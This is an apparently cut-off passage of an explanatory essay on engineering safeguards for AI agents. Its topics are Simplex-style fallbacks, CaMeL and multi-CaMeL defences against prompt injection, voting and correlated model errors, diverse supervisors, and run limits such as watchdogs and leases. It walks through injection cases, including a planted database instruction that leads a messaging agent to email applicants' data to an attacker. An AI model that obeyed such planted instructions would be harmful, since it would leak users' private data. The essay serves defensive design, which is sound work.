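The checker can hold a doubtful payment while someone investigates, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a solution for such machines, called the Simplex architecture. It combines a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and logic that switches control between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls used the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

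For an aircraft's speed, it works as follows:

1. Engineers define the safe region, such as the speeds at which the aircraft does not stall.
2. Within it, they calculate a smaller *recovery region*, from which the simple controller can still keep the aircraft safe.
3. In flight, the capable controller proposes a command, and the switching logic predicts where the aircraft will be at the next check if it carries out the command.
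4. If the prediction lies inside the recovery region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the aircraft is well inside the recovery region again, the capable controller can resume.

Suppose an aircraft stalls below 120 knots and can lose at most 3 knots per second. The simple controller needs 5 seconds to halt a loss of speed, and the logic checks once a second, so up to 6 seconds can pass before the speed stops falling. The logic therefore has to hand over control by 138 knots (120 + 6 × 3). At 121 knots the aircraft is still flying safely, but it is too late to switch.

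This design is attractive for AI because its guarantee depends on the sensors, the switching logic and the calculation of the recovery region, not on how the capable controller works. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, state a similar requirement for a car's automatic emergency brake: if the car starts in a known set of safe states, braking must keep it in that set. They point out that the system may miss or misclassify a cyclist, in which case even a correct calculation uses the wrong inputs.

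### Why an email is harder than a speed

Sensors can measure speed, and physics limits how quickly it can change. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an email, which no sensor can measure, so there is no margin at which to switch to a safer controller. No controller can recall the email once it is sent. Judging its meaning would probably also require another language model, which would be as hard to verify as the agent it monitors.

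Rueß and Burton use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They say one cause is that designers hand over decisions to the system that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. Judging whether an email to an unhappy supplier is fair is one such decision.

Designers can still monitor things that a program can measure. A *run-time monitor*, which checks a system's actions while it operates, can test whether an email's recipient is on an approved list, check for attachments, and count the emails sent in the past hour, though it cannot tell whether an email is misleading. The invoice company could also have its own simple controller, a program that pays only rent and electricity at their usual amounts and holds everything else for a clerk.

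In their survey, Al-Refai and colleagues find that engineers of robots and self-driving vehicles often verify the low-level monitor but not the AI planner above it. Studies rarely report how often the planner proposes unsafe commands, or whether a safe fallback exists when both layers are uncertain. The rate of unsafe commands matters because a monitor that misses 1% of them lets through ten a day if the planner proposes a thousand a day, but one every hundred days if it proposes one a day.

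### Separating the plan from the data

Fixed forms work for invoices because the company needs the same few facts from each one. An office assistant receives requests that nobody foresaw, and it has to read free text to carry them out. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for this situation in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models, one with authority and one without. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

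1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. When a step involves interpreting outside text, a *quarantined* model without any tools reads the text and returns a result.
3. The software running the program stores this result without showing it to the privileged model, and keeps track of which data it came from.
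4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values and their origins against security policies.

Suppose a clerk asks CaMeL to email a supplier a list of its unpaid invoices, and one invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the list to a second address. The program, written before CaMeL reads the invoices, has only one email step, addressed to the supplier, so the hidden text can corrupt the list but cannot add a second email.

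An attacker can still influence the values that pass through the plan. If the plan takes the recipient's address from an email, a forged email can supply a false address without changing any of the steps. The policies are meant to prevent this, for example by forbidding the software to send private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it. This protection depends on someone writing good policies, which for an open-ended assistant raises the problem of the semantic gap again.

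Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with malicious instructions planted in emails and other data. *PromptArmor* (2025) explains that AgentDojo compares the final state of the simulated environment with the expected one to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. With CaMeL's security guarantees in place, the agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

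*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. But *ToolFence* (2026) ran CaMeL and other defences on the same benchmark and found CaMeL significantly slower than methods that only filter text or adjust the instructions. The delay hardly matters for a payment that can wait overnight.

### Secure agents that are insecure together

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a team of agents is not secure even if each member uses it.

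Researchers built a team with an orchestrator that assigns work, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends messages. The user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans exactly, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

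Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because an agent takes as a trusted instruction what the previous agent treated as untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. This resembles the form in the invoice system, except that multi-CaMeL allows the data to be free text.

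On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% figure probably understates the risk from an attacker who deliberately targets the gap between agents, as the researchers did in their demonstration. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

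### The cost of splitting work among AI agents

Adding components also adds handoffs that can go wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs from seven software frameworks. From 150 of these records, they identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Human annotators agreed closely on how to label the failures.

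An earlier edition, based on about 200 records, attributed 42% of failures to design and specification, 37% to misalignment between agents and 21% to checking, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), conclude that better models alone will not remove these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable.

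These percentages describe how multi-agent systems fail, but not whether they fail more often than a single agent. They also come from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that some failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot happen when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures appear only when agents hold private information or work for different people. The strict separation in the invoice system would therefore remove some of these problems and introduce others.

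Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did compare teams with single agents. They ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation, using the same tools and the same overall computing budget. Averaged over six benchmarks, the results were:

| Organisation | Tasks completed | Extra reasoning turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | none | 1.0 |
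| Independent: agents work alone and the system joins their answers | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised: agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised: an orchestrator assigns and checks work | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid: an orchestrator, plus some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The amplification figures in the last column estimate how much extra work results from coordination failures, based on the records of each run. They are not ratios of failure rates. Independent teams have a figure of 17.2 but failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (on 63% of tasks, compared with 53%). The amplification figure also did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination.

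Results for individual tasks differed widely from these averages. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, regulation and operations in parallel. Independent teams did 70% worse at planning in a version of Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark, adding agents tended to reduce performance. Processing an invoice, like the Minecraft task, is a sequence of dependent steps, so the company should not expect splitting the work to make its system more capable. But the system's handoffs are short forms and half of its components are ordinary code, so its performance could fall much less than in the Minecraft task.

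The evidence for a central orchestrator is mixed. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower error amplification in centralised teams to the orchestrator, which checks work before passing it on. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of collaborating agents, found that errors spread quickly through a central hub and more slowly when agents communicated without one. Both results could be correct, since a hub can stop an error if it checks what it receives but delivers the error to everyone if it only relays messages. The invoice system puts its central check in ordinary code, which a persuasive message cannot influence.

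The main limitation of Kim and colleagues' study for safety is that it gave every form of organisation the same tools. It divided the work but not the authority, so its results measure the overhead of coordination and not how much harm narrow permissions prevent.

### Many narrow services instead of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that highly capable AI could consist of many services instead of a single agent pursuing long-term goals. Each service would perform a limited task with limited resources and then stop. One might translate documents and another might design circuits, while others develop and test new services. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could do, and people would still decide what to use them for.

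If Drexler is right, society can have the benefits of advanced AI without giving any one system broad, lasting authority. A translation service doesn't need a bank account or memories of last month's work. People can also test a service against a narrow specification, which is much harder to do with an agent whose job is to do whatever is useful.

Critics reply that narrow components can together do something that none of them was authorised to do. Suppose one service is allowed to read payroll data and write reports to a shared folder, and another is allowed to email reports from that folder to outside accountants. If the first service includes a table of salaries in a report, the second sends it out of the company. Both services stay within their permissions, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem. Checking each component therefore cannot replace checking the whole, as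 *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes about AI systems in general.

This reply seems correct, but it supports adding controls over the whole system more than returning to a single agent. The company could label the salary data as private and have the mail server refuse any file that carries the label, however many services have handled it. CaMeL applies this principle by tracking where each value came from. A single agent with access to both payroll and email could leak the same table, and there would be no handoff where the system could catch it.

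Cost is a more practical difficulty for Drexler's proposal. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralised teams took almost four times as many reasoning turns as a single agent to complete about the same share of tasks. A company that splits its agent for safety will therefore be tempted to merge the parts again. It can lower the cost by using ordinary code wherever a fixed rule is enough, since a program that compares two numbers costs almost nothing to run.

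### What engineers already do

Al-Refai and colleagues reviewed AI agents in power systems, robotics and vehicles, high-performance computing, and communication networks. In all four, they found that the most credible systems have bounded autonomy. In power systems, for example, a language model interprets an operator's request, but conventional software calculates the flow of electricity. In communication networks, the system converts a plain-language request into a structured form before it changes any settings. Al-Refai and colleagues regard this pattern across the four fields as the strongest evidence in their survey that unrestricted autonomy is not yet viable in critical infrastructure.

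The survey shows that experienced engineers limit what AI agents can do, and that agents can still be useful within those limits. It does not measure how much harm the limits prevent, because it does not compare bounded systems with unbounded ones doing the same work. Its reasoning may also be partly circular, since reviewers who value safety are likely to find bounded systems more credible. The four fields are also not fully independent, because they use similar language models and share a tradition of safety engineering. Many of the works it covers are roadmaps, reviews or simulations rather than systems in daily use.

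Measuring the effect would require running the same agent on the same tasks with broad and with narrow permissions, then counting harmful actions and completed tasks. The AgentDojo tests of CaMeL come close to this, but they use simulated offices and attacks that researchers wrote in advance.

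## Using redundant components and votes to catch errors

Narrow permissions limit the damage from wrong decisions but don't prevent them. If the reader in the invoice system records the wrong due date, every later component can work as designed and the company will still pay late. To catch such errors, a designer can have something else repeat or check the work.

### Spares, voting copies and checkers

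A *spare* takes over when the main part fails, so it helps only if the failure is detected. Suppose the main reader and its spare each work 90% of the time, and an alarm detects a share *c* of the main reader's failures. The pair then works with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × *c* × 0.9, which is 0.99 if the alarm detects every failure and 0.9 if it detects none. A crash is easy to detect because the program stops responding, but a model that misreads a date keeps running as usual, so a spare does almost nothing about wrong answers.

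*Voting copies* do the same job at the same time, and the system follows the majority. They need no alarm, because an error in one copy shows up as a disagreement with the others.

A *checker* tests whether a result meets some condition, without repeating the work. The invoice system's checker, for example, compares an amount with the purchase order. Raik Brinkmann, the chief executive of OneSpin Solutions, considers a second system of this kind the best way to control AI, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The checker's designer has to decide in advance which bad situations it should catch, and it may miss any that nobody thought of.

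### The arithmetic of a two-out-of-three vote

Suppose three copies answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability *r*³. There are three ways for exactly one copy to be wrong, each with probability *r*²(1 − *r*). The majority is right in all of these cases, so its reliability *R* is

**R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³**

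| One copy is right | The majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 |

If three copies of a model are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Voting raises the error rate when each copy is right less than half the time, because the majority is then usually wrong. A company therefore cannot use voting to make up for a model that is bad at the task.

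The vote counter can fail too. If it works with probability *v*, the whole system works with probability *v* × *R*. When each copy works with probability 0.9, a vote counter that works less than about 93% of the time makes the system less reliable than a single copy. A short program that compares three numbers easily exceeds that threshold, but a language model asked to weigh three opinions might not.

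*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can get the most votes even when each voter is right less than half the time, provided the errors are spread across many different wrong answers. If four of ten voters correctly read an amount as 1,200, that answer wins when the other six read six different amounts, but loses when all six misread the same smudged digit in the same way.

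### Stopping when two copies disagree

If two copies disagree, at least one has made an error, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Detecting the error is enough if the system has a safe state to switch to. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could land using backup procedures. On the railway around Gothenburg in Sweden, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

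The invoice company can likewise hold a payment when two models disagree about it. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 1% of payments. They disagree on about 18%, which go to a clerk. Adding a third such model and taking the majority vote would save the clerk's time but get 2.8% of payments wrong.

### When one cause breaks several parts

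All of these figures assume independent errors. Engineers often account for shared causes with the *beta-factor model*, in which β is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause affecting all the parts at once. If each of two parts fails with probability *q*, then

**P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²**

The term βq covers failures from shared causes, and the squared term covers independent failures that coincide. If two parts each fail once in 100 uses, and a tenth of those failures come from shared causes, the chance that both fail together is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 900. Without shared causes it would be 1 in 10,000.

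| Parts, each failing 1 time in 100 | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|
| Two, no shared failures | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 900 |
| Three, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, a twentieth of failures shared | about 1 in 1,700 |

A third component hardly helps, because it is exposed to the same shared cause of failure as the other two. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause helps much more, so spending money on making the components different usually does more good than adding another.

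β is hard to measure because parts that rarely fail provide few failures to count, so engineers often have to estimate it from experience with other equipment. An attacker can also raise β. A fraudster who finds a sentence that fools both invoice models will use it every time, and nearly every failure on those invoices will be shared.

Whether redundancy helps also depends on the type of fault. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts hardware that wears out with software that contains design faults. Pumps wear out at different times, so their failures are largely independent and a spare is valuable, but a design fault is present in every copy from the start. Hardware can have design faults too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

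### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Running three copies of one program cannot protect against a mistake in the program. *N-version programming* is meant to solve this by having several people or teams write their own versions from the same specification. The versions run side by side and vote. Its supporters expected people working separately to make different mistakes, so their programs would rarely fail on the same input.

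Knight and Leveson doubted this. They suspected that people make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem even when they never talk to each other.

To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid accidentally giving hints. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program.

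Knight and Leveson ran each of the 27 resulting programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests. They counted a discrepancy in any of 241 intermediate and final values as a failure.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But their failures clustered, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

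Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 700 inputs in a million, while a majority of three programs failed on about 40, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If three programs with that average failure rate had failed independently, a majority would have failed on only about 1.5 inputs in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 25.

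Programs that failed together often had different faults. Some of these faults were in unrelated parts of the programs, but the same unusual input triggered them. Comparing the code of two programs for identical mistakes therefore does not show whether they will fail together.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers and a casual process, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own later experiment with six programs, in which they found very few identical faults.

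In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 cases only confirmed that the programs were fit for the study. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by one of the critics, although Knight and Leveson conceded that his inputs may have been unusually hard. They also objected that the later six-program study counted identical faults and did not test whether failures coincided.

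Their best evidence came from a separate NASA-led project that collected 20 programs from four universities. The project used a process close to the one the critics favoured, and one of the critics was on the team. It also found that the programs did not fail independently. A single program failed on about 0.6% of inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 0.02%. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about 0.01%. Shared failures therefore made voting less reliable, but by much less than in the original experiment.

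Knight and Leveson are a party to the dispute, so their reply is not neutral. But their critics had no controlled experiment showing that a better process makes failures independent. Knight and Leveson's result is also narrower than people on both sides sometimes suggested. It concerns one problem, and it refutes the assumption of independence without showing that voting is useless.

The main practical obstacle used to be cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started to experiment with the idea again (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). But versions from a single language model all come from the same training, whereas Knight and Leveson's students had at least studied different subjects and had different amounts of experience.

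### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared teams of agents.) They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
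|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors a little. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by more than 5 points when either model was one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added nearly 7 points and sharing an architecture nearly 8. In both sets, more accurate models made more similar errors even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these shared features.

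Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Simple agreement is misleading because two good models agree often just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their results match on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

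**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A score of 0 means the two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means they are identical. If the two models in the example matched on 91% of questions, the simple version of this score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option.

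Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained only a small part of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models also resemble a good judge more closely, but it remained for every judge after they controlled for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

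Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. If the invoice company uses one model to read bills and a similar model to measure the first one's error rate, the measured rate will probably be too low.

Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, where even voters with nothing else in common can pick the same tempting wrong option. Agents that write free text have more ways to be wrong, so their errors could coincide less often, but neither study measured this.

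### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Work from 2026 expresses the problem as a number of *effective votes*. If *N* voters have an average correlation ρ between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they carry about as much information as

**N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

independent voters. As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. A panel with a correlation of 0.5 cannot be worth more than two votes, even with a thousand members.

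*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above 2.6. On the main dataset, the majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent voters with the same strengths and weaknesses would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

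Unanimous verdicts were also less trustworthy than they looked. On the 319 questions where all nine models agreed, the verdict was right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers.

The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included many questions that divided them. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth about two votes when choosing the better of two responses, a task on which it was far more accurate.

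*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the test cases. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The majority vote of three independent models, each 92% accurate, would be right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone.

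Smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, made more errors but different ones. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the panel's effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. On one dataset, this mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%. On the other, it reached 91.5% but was less accurate than the three frontier judges alone, because the weaker judges sometimes outvoted the stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using effective votes to predict how accurate a majority will be.

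A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was correct on 98.4% of legal questions. The best model scored 90.5%, but the majority vote scored only 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These results give little reason to expect much from polling several strong models, at least when they all see only the same question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) concludes from the same mathematics that a system should examine the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers. This may catch a faulty argument, but a language model doing the examining could share the other models' blind spots.

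### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result in favour of voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models working alone went wrong within a few hundred moves.

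Their system, MAKER, treats every move as a separate task:

1. The software gives a model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words) or breaks the required format.
4. Each remaining reply counts as one vote, and the software keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
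5. The winning answer supplies the position for the next move.

Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance of success by assuming the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree on a single alternative. If each reply is right with probability *p*, the vote is a race between two answers, and the right one wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). A task of *s* steps succeeds only if every vote does:

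**P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)**

For *p* = 0.99, the ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 0.0101. With *k* = 3, its cube is about 1.03 in a million, so a run of a million steps has about one wrong vote on average and about a 36% chance of having none. With *k* = 4, the expected number of wrong votes falls to about 0.01.

| Lead required (*k*) | Replies per step, on average | Chance of a million correct steps |
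|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1.0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote raises the cost by a third and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would not need a much larger lead.

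In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model whose short replies were wrong about once in 1,000 moves. With *k* = 3, the system completed all the moves without an error.

In the experiment, discarding suspect replies helped mainly by reducing correlated errors. A reply that is too long or badly formatted suggests that the model has become confused and that its answer is more likely to be wrong. When the software tried to repair badly formatted replies instead, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding those replies prevented some but not all of these double errors. A few moves remained unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

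A single such move can ruin the result. Suppose the model is right only 40% of the time on one move in the million, and its wrong replies all agree. With *k* = 3, the right answer wins that vote 23% of the time, and with *k* = 4 only 16%. Extra votes then make failure more likely, as they do in the two-out-of-three formula when *r* is below 0.5.

### Why the puzzle is a favourable case

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Each step had exactly one correct move, which could be worked out from the position of the disks and the previous move. The software could count votes by checking whether replies matched exactly. Because the correct moves were known, the researchers could measure the model's error rate on a sample before choosing *k*. Nobody was trying to mislead the model, and asking again had no consequences because no disk moved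 until the vote was over.

Few office tasks are like this. Two good replies to an unhappy supplier will almost never match word for word, so another model has to decide whether they mean the same thing. People may not agree on whether an invoice is suspicious. And if an invoice contains a planted instruction, every copy of the model reads it, so the wrong answer may reach a four-vote lead faster than usual.

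Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and largely leave devising plans to future work. They accept that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, which they used only as a test of long tasks. They also suggest that splitting work into tiny steps would make AI safer, because each call receives little information and can influence little, but they did not test this.

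The method should still be useful for the parts of a job that resemble the puzzle. For example, copying a supplier number from a clearly printed form has one correct answer, software can check whether two readings match exactly, and the main risk is random slips. Three or four readings of each form would probably catch nearly all of these slips. Deciding whether to trust the form requires a different kind of check.

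### Buying diversity

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes a design called *diverse supervisors*, which is meant for tests of powerful AI agents but works the same way for an agent in daily use. Before the agent carries out an action, several supervisors (AI models, people or both) each receive the proposed action along with the agent's task, permissions and past actions. They assess the action separately before comparing their findings. Ordinary software that the agent cannot bypass then allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person.

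In Lu's example, an agent tries to upload a message to a shared software package service. A supervisor that checks only permissions might find nothing wrong. Another that checks the effect on other systems might detect that the message would open a channel between agents that are supposed to work separately.

Supervisors can differ in the model they use, the evidence they look at or the method they apply. The studies of correlated errors suggest that changing the model is the weakest of these. In the invoice system, the options look like this:

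| Source of diversity | Errors it can catch | What the checks still share |
|---|---|---|
| More replies from the same model | Random slips | The model's blind spots and the invoice |
| A model from another company | Quirks of one model | Much of the training data and the invoice |
| Different evidence, such as the delivery record | False or manipulated invoices | Mistakes in the company's own records |
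| A different method, such as a fixed rule in code | Misreadings and persuasive text | Any false data that the rule relies on |
| A phone call to the supplier's known number | Forged bank details | The phone number on file |

Checking against separate evidence is especially useful for catching fraud. The same model that processed a forged invoice can catch the forgery by comparing the invoice with the warehouse's delivery record, because the fraudster did not write that record.

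Supervisors have less in common when some of them are non-AI checks. Lu points out that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than doing the task. A network rule can block an agent from the public internet without analyzing the agent's plan, and the bank rule on new accounts can be applied without interpreting the invoice. Such rules work only for conditions that a program can measure.

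Lu warns that an action is not necessarily safe just because supervisors agree on it, since they may rely on the same false information or overlook the same risk. Kohli's unanimous panel, which was wrong about one question in eleven, supports this. Lu proposes a design but does not test it experimentally or estimate how many dangerous actions it would catch.

### Deciding what happens when the checks disagree

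A majority vote is often the wrong way to combine diverse checks. If two models approve a payment after reading a forged invoice, and a bank rule refuses it because the account is three days old, a majority vote would let the payment through even though both approvals relied on the same forgery. When an action can cause serious harm, it is better to let any single check hold it.

Holding a payment when any one check objects causes more false alarms. If three checks each wrongly object to 2% of good payments, independently of one another, the company will hold about 6% of good payments. That may be acceptable for payments to new accounts but excessive for the monthly electricity bill, so the company could require all three checks for the former and a single rule for the latter. Lu similarly wants designers to specify in advance which assessments each type of request needs and when a request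 should go to a person.

The company can find out how much a second check adds by running both checks on old invoices whose outcome it knows. Suppose 200 of them were bad and each check misses 10. If the checks were independent, they would both miss an average of about 0.5 invoices. If six of the ten misses are the same, the second check still catches four bad invoices that the first one missed, but six get past both, so the company should not multiply the two error rates. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on a vote.

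Such a test can miss an attack aimed at only some of the judges. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a vulnerable group, the average correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. A low correlation on old invoices is therefore weak evidence that the judges will catch a new kind of fraud, and the company should add forged invoices to the test set.

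Supervisors also take time to decide. If three assessments take 40 seconds and a person needs another 10 minutes to settle a disagreement, the action has to wait that long, or it may cause harm before they reach a decision. Lu therefore wants the design to specify when activity must stop without waiting for the supervisors to agree, such as when it could affect real systems outside a test.

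## Limiting a run by time, actions and expiring permissions

Voting and supervision stop a bad action only if a voter or supervisor recognises that it is bad. A company can also limit how much an agent does before it has to stop or get permission again. These limits apply even when nobody has noticed a problem, although some harm can happen before they take effect.

### Four ways to limit a run

A *deadline* ends a run at a set time. If the invoice agent starts a batch at 10:00, a scheduling program ends its process at 10:10, whatever the agent is doing.

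A watchdog acts when expected signals stop arriving. Suppose the agent's harness sends a signal about every ten seconds, and each signal resets the watchdog's timer. If the timer reaches 30 seconds, the watchdog blocks further payments and alerts a clerk. The harness should send the signal only when work has advanced, such as when the checker has dealt with another invoice. Otherwise, an agent stuck in a loop will keep resetting the timer.

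A *lease* is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for computers that share files. A workstation that fetches a file from the server also receives a lease on it, which might last ten seconds. During that time the workstation can reuse its copy without asking, because the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation does not answer a request for approval, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change, without having to detect whether the workstation has crashed or lost its connection. In the invoice system, the bank could accept the agent's payment orders until 10:10 and refuse later ones unless someone renews the lease.

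A *budget* limits a quantity such as actions, tokens or money. The payer program refuses any payment that would push the running total over the cap. Nowaczyk recommends budgets partly because an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools can otherwise continue indefinitely.

### Enforcing and renewing the limits

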